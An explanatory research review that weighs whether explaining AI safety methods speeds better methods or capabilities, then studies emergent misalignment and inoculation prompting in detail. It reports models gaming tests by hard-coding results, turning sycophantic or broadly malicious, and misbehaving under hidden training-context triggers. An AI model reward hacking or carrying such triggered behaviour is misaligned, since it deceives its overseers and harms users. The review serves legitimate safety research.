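# Understanding why AI safety methods work: better methods, and the spillover to capabilities

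## The two arguments, and how a case can test them

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, either on their own or through the people who use them. Much of their work is on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend and behave well in situations it wasn't trained for. Researchers usually contrast alignment with capabilities, meaning how well a system performs tasks in general, whatever people use it for. Developers found many of today's alignment methods by trial and error and adopted them before anyone could explain why they worked.

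People disagree about whether explaining why safety methods work is worth the effort. One argument is that someone who knows why a method works will find better methods faster. Critics mostly accept this but argue that the same knowledge also makes AI systems more capable, perhaps sooner than it makes them safer. This side effect is usually called capability spillover, meaning a gain in capabilities that results from safety research or from knowledge that safety work also needs.

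### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining sets the weights. The developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and measures how badly it predicted each next token. That measure is the loss. An algorithm, gradient descent, then works out for every weight which change would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a small step in that direction:

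θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the learning rate, which controls the step size. After many steps the network can continue almost any kind of text, including kinds that no company would want its product to produce.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains the already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. These may be demonstrations of good answers or judgements about which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgements to train a model towards answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate higher. In constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model revises its own training material in line with written principles. Jesse Hoogland, of the research group Timaeus, pointed out in his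 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* that all of these are ordinary deep learning techniques with different data. For example, reinforcement learning makes a model reason better when an automatic checker of maths and code scores its answers, and the same technique becomes RLHF when the scores come from human preferences. If Hoogland is right, spillover from safety work to capabilities should be expected, because both kinds of work use the same techniques.

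Developers can train a model without understanding how it works. They supply data and a score, and gradient descent adjusts the weights, so nobody has to specify the computation the model ends up performing. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note that researchers can record every weight and gradient during training, and they attribute the difficulty of explaining the process to its complexity. They say people still train networks with methods discovered largely through trial and error. Developers choose safety methods in the same way. They keep a method if a bad behaviour becomes rarer on their tests, although several quite different changes inside the model could have produced the same drop.

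AI agents can now run this search themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents proposed 1,601 methods for reducing known faults in models. For each fault they settled on one training method, generally the one that dominates the published literature. On power seeking, 95 per cent of the proposals used preference optimization, mostly direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. But the agents could switch methods. On jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training, they stopped training models to imitate good answers once preference optimization scored higher. They reduced the faults without copying a stronger model, so the search works, but it also adds unnecessary complexity. Methods grew more complicated and scored better over a run,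 but among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score was weaker or even reversed. Larger training sets did not improve scores either.

### What counts as an explanation

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model against a grader, a second model that reads each answer and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether it is helpful. After several thousand steps, the answers are full of the word "yes" and score very highly. Explaining this could mean at least three different things.

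The easiest hypothesis to test is a behavioural one. The word "yes" may itself sway the grader, because the grader's verdict is a continuation of the text, and a text full of "yes" makes another "yes" likely. The developer can test this without looking inside either model with an ablation, which means removing one part of a model or method to see what it contributed. Here, the developer would strip the word from every answer before grading and train again. If the drift stops, the hypothesis has passed the test, but other hypotheses may predict the same outcome.

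Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, and researchers call it mechanistic when it seeks the computation that causes a behaviour. For the grader, that would mean finding the components that carry an earlier "yes" forward to the verdict, switching them off, and checking that the verdict changes. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares models before and after several kinds of alignment training, partly with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to split a model's internal activity into nameable features. Across three model architectures, the autoencoders needed roughly two to three times as many training steps to level off on the aligned models as on the models before alignment, and ended with a larger error. Two variants of preference training, KTO and ORPO, concentrated their effect in fewer and stronger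 feature directions, while the other methods spread it out. Such measurements describe what changed, but they begin to explain a behaviour only when someone alters those directions and the behaviour changes as predicted.

A mathematical derivation, finally, would start from a formula for how the grader reaches its verdict and prove that the highest-scoring answer is one long run of "yes". Derivations about real networks are rare, but one has become standard equipment. The best learning rate for a small network is normally wrong for a large one, so developers used to face expensive tuning at full size. The theorists Greg Yang and Edward Hu, and others after them, wrote the learning rate as

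η = η₀ × width^c

where width is the number of units in a layer, and asked which exponents c keep training well behaved as the width grows without limit. As Simon and colleagues recount, every setting that neither blows up nor does nothing useful ends in one of two regimes. In one the network's internal features stay frozen during training; in the other they evolve. Most tasks require features that evolve, and this singles out one scheme, the maximal update parameterization, or μP. A developer who uses it can tune a small, cheap model and carry the settings over to a large one. In an experiment with transformers (the usual language model design) of several widths, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the standard scheme and stayed nearly constant under μP.

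Even this explanation is incomplete. The proof is for infinitely wide models, and real models are far from that. Simon and colleagues say the theory does not fully account for how well the transfer works in practice. A derivation is exact only under its assumptions, which may not hold for a given real model.

### The case for finding out why

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts AI research into capabilities, alignment capabilities and alignment science. Capabilities research makes systems better at any sort of task. Alignment capabilities research develops training algorithms that make systems more helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic includes RLHF in this category, though some people doubt that it was ever safety research. Alignment science tries to establish whether systems really are aligned, how well the training methods work, and how far their success will extend to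 more capable models. Anthropic compares alignment capabilities research to a blue team that builds defences, and alignment science to a red team that looks for holes in them.

Explaining why safety methods work is mainly a task for alignment science, and Anthropic says the value of these explanations depends on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows yet. If alignment turns out to be tractable, better training algorithms may be the company's most useful output. The harder it is, the more everyone will need to know where those algorithms fail. Someone who expects current methods to keep working therefore has less reason to fund research into explanations. Anthropic made what it called a "big, risky bet" on mechanistic interpretability, hoping to one day review a model the way engineers review code.

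The argument that explanations produce better methods has four steps, and they do not all have the same support.

Explaining why a method works narrows the search for a better one. A fine-tuning method involves many choices, such as the algorithm, the learning rate, and the source, wording and number of the examples. Ten choices with four options each give 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million. If an explanation establishes that only two of the choices matter, sixteen combinations remain. A false explanation also narrows the search, but it may exclude the options that work. Anthropic recalls that for a long time researchers widely assumed, on theoretical grounds, that networks would get stuck in local minima (settings of the weights that are far from the best but that no small step can improve), yet the networks learned anyway.

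Economic history has a well-known version of this step. Joel Mokyr, who received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, separates prescriptive knowledge, such as recipes and drawings for how to do something, from propositional knowledge of why it works. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the popular account of the prize edited by Kerstin Enflo and John Hassler, describes inventors before the Industrial Revolution as mostly having recipes. Their attempts were often haphazard, and some of them spent their time on perpetual motion machines that a person with the right theory would have known to be hopeless. Growth became continuous when each kind of knowledge began to advance the other. Insight into atmospheric pressure and vacuums helped improve the steam engine, and an understanding of how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron helped improve steel. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis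 saw that deaths among new mothers fell sharply when doctors washed their hands. His method worked without a theory, but because he could not explain why, he convinced fewer people than he might have with a theory of bacteria.

Explanations also show which parts of a method are unnecessary. The automated researchers kept adding components, and the comparison within stages of a run suggests that some of them contributed little. Someone who knows which component makes the method work can remove the others, which saves computation and avoids any side effects they might have. A simple ablation is often enough to identify that component, and it requires a hypothesis about behaviour and a second training run, but no theory of deep learning.

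The claim that explanations predict failure matters most for safety. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out that two networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their answers in different ways. The networks may then behave differently on new kinds of input, and tests on familiar input won't reveal this in advance. Alignment methods shape the data, the data shape the computation inside the model, and that computation determines what the model does in new situations. The paper argues that because nobody understands this process, there are no grounds for confidence that the methods will keep working for advanced systems.

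They support the point with singular learning theory, a framework that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. It treats learning as Bayesian inference, in which every setting of the weights has a probability that changes as data arrive. Take two candidate solutions, a simple one u and a complex one v, where v fits the data slightly better. After n examples, each solution has a cost of approximately

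nℓ + λ log n

with ℓ the average loss and λ a measure of the solution's complexity. The solution with the lower cost is the more probable. So the simple solution wins as long as

n / log n < (λᵥ − λᵤ) / (ℓᵤ − ℓᵥ)

and the more accurate one wins after that. If the gap in complexity is 10 and the gap in loss is 0.001, the switch comes at about 117,000 examples. Now let v be the behaviour the developers intended, with all its exceptions and fine distinctions, and u a crude shortcut that agrees with it nearly everywhere. The training data may specify v perfectly, and a finite amount of training may still deliver u.

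This shows that such a failure is possible in principle, but it doesn't show that it happens in language models, because gradient descent is not Bayesian inference. Carroll and colleagues, whose experiment Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite, did find the predicted order in small transformers that had to infer a linear rule from examples in their prompt. Training first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one. But in that experiment the simpler solution generalised, while the complex one had memorised its training tasks. The theory is about how simple a solution is, and whether the simpler solution is also the bad one depends on the case.

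The last step is that explanations carry over to new models. A recipe tuned on one model is evidence about that model and may not work on others. This problem is acute for safety methods because developers apply them to systems more capable than any they have tested them on. μP is the clearest example of an explanation that did carry over, and it made large models cheaper to train.

### Why understanding might help capabilities first

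The counterargument is more uncomfortable than ordinary scepticism about theory because it comes from alignment researchers who think that aligning very capable systems is hard and probably requires a science of AI minds. Their premise is that trained networks are disorganised inside. Gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss, so a large model contains coincidences, duplicated work and hacks that happen to function. Researchers have to sort these out to point the system reliably at a goal. But the same disorder makes the system inefficient and error-prone, and occasionally makes it work against itself. So, they argue, anyone who sorts it out for alignment will also see how to make the system reach correct conclusions faster.

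Proponents of this argument also claim that the first large gains in capabilities would arrive before the first large gains in alignment, because it is probably easier to notice that a model does something wastefully than to notice that it aims at the wrong thing. Alignment work would then always be catching up, since each advance in understanding would give someone in the field a few ideas for a stronger system, which researchers would then need to understand too. The proponents conclude that society cannot rely on explanatory research to win a race against capabilities, and needs some way to hold capabilities back while the research goes on.

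The premise that the two kinds of gain share a source is fairly secure. μP illustrates it, and so does Hoogland's observation that alignment and capabilities training differ mainly in their data. The claim about order is a guess, as its proponents acknowledge. One point in its favour is that developers can easily check a capability gain, because the loss goes down or the benchmark score goes up, and then put the change into the next model. An apparent alignment gain is harder to check, because the model may have merely learned to pass the test. One point against the claim is that the field reached its present capabilities with essentially no theory of how structure in a network leads to generalisation, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues observe. If capabilities can advance without understanding and alignment cannot, then understanding is worth more to alignment. But that inference is weaker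 than it looks, because developers could do without μP and it still saved them money.

The history of steam power gives some support to both sides. Hoogland describes a boiler explosion that killed ten people on a steam packet at Norwich in 1817. A select committee of the House of Commons then recommended safety valves, pressure tests before use, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. Thermodynamics followed some decades later, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues take the episode to show that theory becomes necessary for safety when engineers push machines far outside their normal conditions. Yet the committee's remedies were practical and didn't require the theory. Engineers already knew that higher pressures and temperatures gave more work for the same fuel, so a science of heat that made boilers safer was bound to help people who wanted stronger engines too.

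### Sorting research, and doing without theory

Funders can't easily avoid this problem by supporting only the research that helps alignment, because research is hard to classify by its effects. Good explanations tend to connect subjects that seemed separate. Physicists who studied the motions of the planets found laws that apply to every object on earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led to principles that cover all of life. A real advance in understanding neural networks would presumably have many uses, most of them unforeseen. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how great the danger is. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless may see harm in a result that a more optimistic colleague counts as progress. Much machine learning research also fits neither category, because it improves performance on some narrow task.

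People have proposed two ways to distinguish alignment research from capabilities research. The first goes by intention and counts research as alignment research if its goal is to make AI systems aligned. Researchers can easily apply this test to their own work, but it is harder to apply to other people's papers. It also doesn't clearly classify work by scientists who simply want to know how neural networks work, and that kind of curiosity has produced many of the great discoveries. The second goes by the character of the work, favouring research into a model's worst behaviour over its average behaviour, and into its internal computation over its outputs. These preferences are sensible, but they are still guesses about which research will benefit safety more than capabilities. Unlike these two approaches, the claim that measurement can separate safety gains from capability gains requires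 data on both.

Some people reply that nobody needs the explanations, since engineering often works before theory can explain it. Aeroplanes are the usual example. Orville and Wilbur Wright found the published aerodynamic data unreliable, so they tested more than two hundred wing shapes in their own wind tunnel, and they made about a thousand glides before adding an engine. Simon and colleagues agree that trial and error came before aerodynamic theory, but add that the theory then made better aircraft possible. The Wrights' method does not fit easily on either side of the argument, because they had no full theory of flight but went well beyond trial and error, taking measurements to find out why one wing did better than another.

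Anthropic similarly holds that the space of possible systems and failures is too large to explore by reasoning alone, and that experiments must constantly inform safety research. Some sceptics go further and doubt that anyone will ever understand a large network well enough for safety, in which case effort should go into guardrails and policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that this may be true. Simon and colleagues respond with the more modest goal of developing local theories of single parts of the training process, which are useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole. On that view, whether large networks can be explained in general matters less than how well particular explanations have worked.

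### Four questions to ask of a case

A case is an explanation together with the method or model design that followed it. It can count for or against the two arguments only if we know several things about it that success stories tend to leave out.

1. Did the explanation come first, and did researchers derive the method from it? A paper may present an idea and then a method although its writers found the method by tinkering and supplied the idea afterwards. The strongest evidence is an explanation that pointed to something no one had tried. It also matters whether trial and error would have reached the same place at about the same time, which is a more serious possibility now that agents can work through sixteen hundred proposals.

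2. Did anyone test the explanation itself? The success of the method is weak support, because rival explanations often predict the same success. A proper test has an outcome that would have been different had the explanation been false: an ablation that removes the supposed cause, an intervention on the model's internals, or a numerical prediction like the constant learning rate under μP.

3. Did the gain hold out-of-distribution, that is, on inputs unlike the examples the model was trained on? Many methods reduce a fault on the kind of prompt that developers used in training. The case for explanations rests on the harder situations, and explanations have limits of their own there. Newtonian mechanics made excellent predictions in a great many fields, with only small anomalies such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, and it still gives wrong answers near the speed of light.

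4. Did the same explanation help capabilities, or attackers? An account of what holds a safeguard in place is also an account of how to remove it, so the beneficiaries may include people who want the model to misbehave. A bare yes settles little, since nearly any true statement about neural networks is of some use to somebody who builds them. What bears on the counterargument is how large the benefit was on each side, and which side had it first.

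## Inoculation prompting: an explanation that led to a method and then to its weak point

Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about simple facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task.

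Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe two control experiments from that first study. In one, the model trained on secure answers to the same requests and stayed well behaved. In the other, the answers were still flawed, but the users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned either, although it had trained on exactly the same answers as the misaligned one, so the flawed code could not be the whole cause. Betley's team guessed that the implied intent made the difference, because an assistant looks malicious if it adds flaws without telling the user, but not if the user asked for them.

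### A character the model already had

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the model. They first checked that insecure code wasn't a special case by generating correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to questions about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, and the subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice had the same effect on a reasoning model, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer. The team took this as a sign that training drew on something already in the model. Some of the misaligned reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

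To find it, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the activity of GPT-4o's middle layer, which gave them 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 that had risen most. Then they steered the model with each one, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's internal activity while it runs. Ten features made the original GPT-4o misbehave when added and made the misaligned versions behave better when subtracted. The most effective one represented a toxic persona.

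Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the exercise on four open-weight models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in models that had previously behaved well. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. On this account, a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the ones who would give such answers.

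Wang and colleagues also reported that training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to bring a model trained on insecure code back to zero misalignment on their tests. This remedy didn't need the persona features, but they were useful for detection. The toxic persona feature sometimes rose before the team's ordinary tests showed any misalignment.

### Asking for the behaviour you don't want

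In October 2025, two groups that had each discovered the same training method published it on the same day, in papers both called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). A developer adds to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, trains as usual, and then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The behaviour is then much rarer than it would have been after ordinary training.

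Tan's group demonstrated this with a toy experiment. They rewrote the answers to school maths problems in capitalised Spanish and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model then answered unrelated questions in capitalised Spanish too. Next, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 with "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt of every training example (the text in which a developer tells a model how to behave before the user writes anything). When tested without that instruction, the new model almost never spoke Spanish but still often used capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model spoke Spanish in ordinary letters. However, inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it learn capitals less well, which didn't happen in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

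They then tried three narrow datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One was Betley's insecure code. Another contained mild reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test without doing the task it is supposed to measure. The third showed an assistant with unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. It contains nothing harmful but still made GPT-4.1 somewhat misaligned. A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced the misalignment from all three. The models kept the narrow habits they were trained on, so the insecure-code model still wrote insecure code.

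Wichers and colleagues tested whether a model could learn useful skills from flawed data without learning the flaws. In one of their four settings, they trained Qwen 2 7B on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the result of the one visible test. Models trained with an instruction to cheat later cheated less and solved more problems properly than models trained without one. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model did better than it had before training, even though the training data contained no honest solutions. In the other settings, the unwanted lesson was to judge restaurant reviews by whether they mentioned ambiance, to agree with users who make mistakes in arithmetic (a form of sycophancy), or to be abusive in online arguments. The method helped in each setting, but some instructions failed. Changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond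 as if" made one instruction much less effective.

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested the method under more realistic conditions. They studied models that learned to reward hack in the company's production reinforcement learning environments and became broadly misaligned as a result. When the researchers told the models in the training prompt that hacking was acceptable, misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Anthropic has since started using inoculation prompting when it trains Claude.

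### Why this might work

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change everywhere. The arithmetic of a single token shows what this means. A model gives every possible next token k a score z(k), called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp z(k) / Σⱼ exp z(j)

If y is the token in the training answer, the loss is −log p(y), and its gradient on the scores is

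∂L/∂z(y) = p(y) − 1, and ∂L/∂z(k) = p(k) for every other token k

So training raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p(y) and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability.

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a training answer begins with "Hola". With no instruction, the model gives this token a probability of 0.02, and the push is 0.98. With "You always speak in Spanish" in the prompt, the probability rises to 0.80, the push falls to 0.20, and the loss on that token drops from 3.91 to 0.22. Training computes every weight change from these pushes, so, other things being equal, the weights move about a fifth as far.

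The gradient on the rivals suggests why the method can be selective. Suppose the answer begins with "HOLA". Without the instruction, the main rival is "Hello", and making "HOLA" more likely and "Hello" less likely teaches the model Spanish and capitals together. With the instruction, the main rival is "Hola", which differs from "HOLA" only in its capitals, so the model mostly learns to use capitals.

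This account predicts that an instruction will help only if it makes the trait more likely, and several tests by Tan and colleagues support this. On the insecure-code data, an instruction describing malice worked, and so did one describing subtle errors in code. A placebo with nearly the same wording but no mention of errors didn't work, and neither did a meaningless string. After the researchers taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, the instruction "You are Bob" inoculated against Spanish. Naming a second character, Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a much weaker effect.

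Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training, and compared this with how well it inoculated. The correlations were 0.57 for cheating in the Mixtral model, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for abuse and 0.90 for the restaurant reviews. In a fifth case, none of the instructions made the Qwen 2 model cheat before training, yet several inoculated it. The simple account doesn't predict this result, though the instructions may have raised the probability of cheating by too little to show up in samples.

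A member of the Wichers project wrote in the discussion below *Inoculation prompting*, the joint announcement of the two papers, that the project's original theory was probably wrong. The researchers had thought an instruction to cheat turns cheating into obedience, so the model never learns to disobey. The new guess is that the instruction makes the model behave even worse than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen its reward-hacking persona. That is closer to OpenAI's findings about personas, though nobody had tested it directly.

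### The behaviour comes back near the training context

In the illustration, the instruction reduced the push to 0.20, not to zero. Because the instruction appears in every training example, the model can eliminate the remaining push by learning to show the trait whenever the instruction is present. Tan and colleagues recognized this possibility and reported that inoculated models still misbehaved under various system prompts, including some with harmless meanings. The title of the 2026 conference version of *Inoculation Prompting* has "reduce" where the first version had "suppress".

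Dubiński and colleagues, including Betley and Tan, investigated this systematically. They use the term conditional misalignment for misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the training context. They found it after inoculation and after two other popular remedies: mixing bad data with harmless data, and training on harmless data afterwards. Even Betley's classroom control showed it.

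| What the developer did | Model | Misaligned answers, standard test | Same questions with a training cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed 20% insecure code with harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixed 20% insecure code with harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Trained on insecure code, then on 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41% |
| Had users ask for the insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1% |

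The cues were superficial features of the training data, such as a request to format the answer like code. They brought out misbehaviour as broad as in the original experiments. Harmless training data worked much better when it came after the bad data than when the two were mixed, although a small effect remained.

Inoculated models responded to a wider and less predictable range of cues. GPT-4.1, inoculated on insecure code, gave misaligned answers under several system prompts that only asked it to be honest or direct. The original model and one trained on secure code did not do so under the same prompts, so the prompts alone can't explain the result. These controls are needed because a prompt that openly requests malice may draw misaligned answers even from a model that never saw bad data.

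In another experiment, the training data contained 90 harmless-looking answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31 per cent of answers when asked its name in a special format from the training data. Inoculation cut this to 1 per cent or less in seven of ten training runs. But when the researchers restored the training instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent, well above the rate without inoculation. Prompts that shared only a few words with the instruction also had an effect, as did some with the opposite meaning. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only close copies of it brought the persona back. The choice of instruction evidently matters a lot, and nobody has a reliable rule for choosing it.

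These experiments used supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers, whereas Anthropic's reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it has just produced. Dubiński and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 write its own wrong answers to trivia questions and trained it on those. The training instruction then triggered misalignment in 11.6 per cent of answers, compared with 21.6 per cent when another model had written the training data, and harmless variants of the instruction no longer had any effect. The same change didn't help much in Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but didn't remove it. So Anthropic's setting is probably safer than the small experiments suggest, but there is no good reason to think it is immune.

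If harmless prompts can act as triggers, a developer would like to know which ones. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared two ways of predicting this in Qwen2.5 models. One measures how similar a prompt's text is to the inoculation prompt. The other measures how close the model's internal state, just before it starts to answer, is to its average state during inoculated training. For misalignment in the 7B model, the strength of the trigger had a rank correlation of 0.89 with internal similarity and 0.67 with text similarity. In the 14B model, the figures were 0.77 and 0.51. The difference was larger for a model inoculated against capital letters. Internal similarity reached 0.90 there, while text similarity had a correlation of −0.24, meaning that prompts with more similar text tended to be slightly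 weaker triggers.

This helps explain why a prompt with the opposite meaning can be a trigger, since the model may represent the two prompts similarly even if a reader would not. It could also help developers find risky prompts before release. But Kwon and colleagues only measured correlations. They did not change the internal state to see whether the behaviour changed too, as Wang and colleagues did with the persona features.

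### Clean data can make it worse

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that adding harmless data to harmful data can strengthen the harmful data's effect instead of diluting it. In one experiment, a model instructed to speak German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never in the control prompts. Training for longer on the original lists didn't have this effect, and training on twenty times as many lists of the same kind produced German in at most 4 per cent of answers.

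The same thing happened with inoculation. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on reward-hacking examples under an inoculation prompt. With only those examples, 6.7 per cent of the model's answers under that prompt were misaligned, about the same as before training. When four fifths of the examples were clean answers under an ordinary prompt, the figure rose to 15.7 per cent. The rate of misaligned answers under the ordinary prompt did not change.

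They suggest a simple regression model as a possible explanation. Each bad example has two features, the task and the trigger, and the learner has to decide which of them predicts the trait. To illustrate with made-up sizes, let the task feature be 3 and the trigger 1, and let the trait equal 1 in every bad example. The learner needs weights such that

3w₁ + w₂ = 1

Regularisation favours small weights, and the smallest that fit are w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1. The task then accounts for 0.9 of the trait and the trigger for only 0.1, so the learner shows very little of the trait when a prompt has the trigger but a different task. Adding clean examples, which have the task but neither the trigger nor the trait, requires 3w₁ = 0. That leaves w₂ = 1, so the trigger alone produces the full trait.

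This is a problem for inoculation because the method adds a distinctive instruction to bad examples, while real training sets also contain many clean examples without it. It also means that a developer who tests a suspicious dataset on its own may find nothing wrong.

### How much of the benefit was real?

If a model can tie a behaviour to its training prompt, any change of prompt between training and testing will make the behaviour look rarer. Two members of Tan's team, Riché and Warncke, call this effect conditionalization, meaning that the model learns a trait mainly for contexts that contain a certain pattern. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), they examined how much of the reported benefit came from this effect. They repeated seven set-ups from the two original papers and added controls with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus.

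Irrelevant prompts suppressed some traits in most of the set-ups, occasionally as well as real inoculation did. On the insecure-code and reward-hacking data, training with one neutral system prompt and testing with another was enough to lower emergent misalignment. Fixed inoculation prompts also often suppressed behaviour the developer wanted to keep, as one would expect if the model was tying everything it learned to the prompt. In the Spanish and capitals experiment, however, irrelevant prompts made both traits generalise better.

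They identified another confound that follows from the gradient. If an instruction asks for exactly what the training data contain, the target tokens are already very likely and 1 − p(y) is close to zero for nearly all of them. The model then learns hardly anything, good or bad, which would look like success in a test that measures only the bad behaviour.

Riché and Warncke still think inoculation is mostly genuine when it works well, but say they can't determine how much of the effect is due to conditionalization. Their experiments used fairly weak models and a single training run per data point. Tan's placebo had no effect on GPT-4.1, so the size of the confound may vary between models or prompts.

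*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provided better evidence by testing three models with 6.9 billion weights. Two had undergone alignment pretraining, which uses curated pretraining text to give a model better expectations of how AI systems behave, and the third had trained on unfiltered text. Strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in all three, from 6.6–7.3 per cent to 0.2–0.3 per cent. Its effect differed by less than 3 percentage points between the two kinds of model, so the two methods didn't interfere with each other. Instructions that asked for the bad trait also worked better than placebos, and some of the protection remained even when the instruction was present at test time. Conditionalization can't easily explain this remaining protection, because it predicts the most misbehaviour when the instruction is present.

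### Attempts at a repair

Riché and Warncke tried to fix this by using thousands of rephrasings of the instruction, so that the model could not rely on one fixed wording. In one set-up, this restored the wanted trait while the unwanted one stayed low, but in most of the others both traits came back. On the insecure-code data, rephrasing eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment. Part of inoculation prompting's benefit apparently depends on the model's reliance on a fixed wording, which also causes the problem.

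*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) uses the contrast between clean and bad examples. Its version of the method sets aside a small group of examples that show only the wanted behaviour, pairs them with many different ordinary prompts, and repeats them during training. All other examples get the inoculation prompt. The paper tested this in six set-ups, with clean examples making up 5 per cent of the data but a quarter of the training. The unwanted trait appeared less often under ordinary prompts than after standard inoculation, and the models kept more of the wanted one. However, someone has to find clean examples and identify them correctly, because bad examples that slipped into the clean group made the leakage considerably worse.

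This is consistent with Clarke and colleagues' results because the effect of clean examples depends on which prompt they appear under. Clean examples under other prompts teach the model that the inoculation prompt predicts the trait, which protects ordinary users but makes that prompt a sharper trigger. Clean examples under the inoculation prompt itself weaken the trigger. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the bad answers under that prompt with clean ones, the trait became rarer there roughly in proportion.

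Other researchers tried to remove the trigger after training. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, start with an inoculated model and collect its answers to ordinary prompts. They then train it to give the same answers when the inoculation prompt is present. Consistency training in general minimises

E[ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ]

where x is a question, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it, f is the model's answer or internal state, and d measures how much the two results differ.

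The repair needed about 200 answers and one pass through them. In a summary of the work, Gautam and Shah report that it reduced misalignment under the restored prompt from between 28.9 and 40.4 per cent to almost zero in three models trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports. Training on 200 examples of ordinary instruction-following helped only partly, so the gain didn't come just from additional training. The repair also worked on paraphrases and indirect cues, where at most 4 per cent of answers remained misaligned, but explicit requests for malice still had more effect on two of the three datasets.

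The main risk is that if a model behaves badly under ordinary prompts, consistency training can spread the bad behaviour to other contexts, because no part of the formula depends on whether the answers are good. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency training methods on 108 models with deliberately induced faults. The methods generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but they made sycophancy worse more often than better. Depending on the method, only 12 to 42 per cent of the runs reduced it. Africa and Mani think that consistency training suppresses brittle faults and reinforces stable ones. A developer who uses it to clean up after inoculation therefore needs to check for faults unrelated to the inoculation prompt.

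Moving inoculation to an earlier stage of training hasn't yet solved the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to attach unsafe behaviour to an invented token before the final stages of training. English words with related meanings still acted as cues, raising the misalignment rate on unfamiliar questions from 0.17 to between 0.27 and 0.37.

### The four questions

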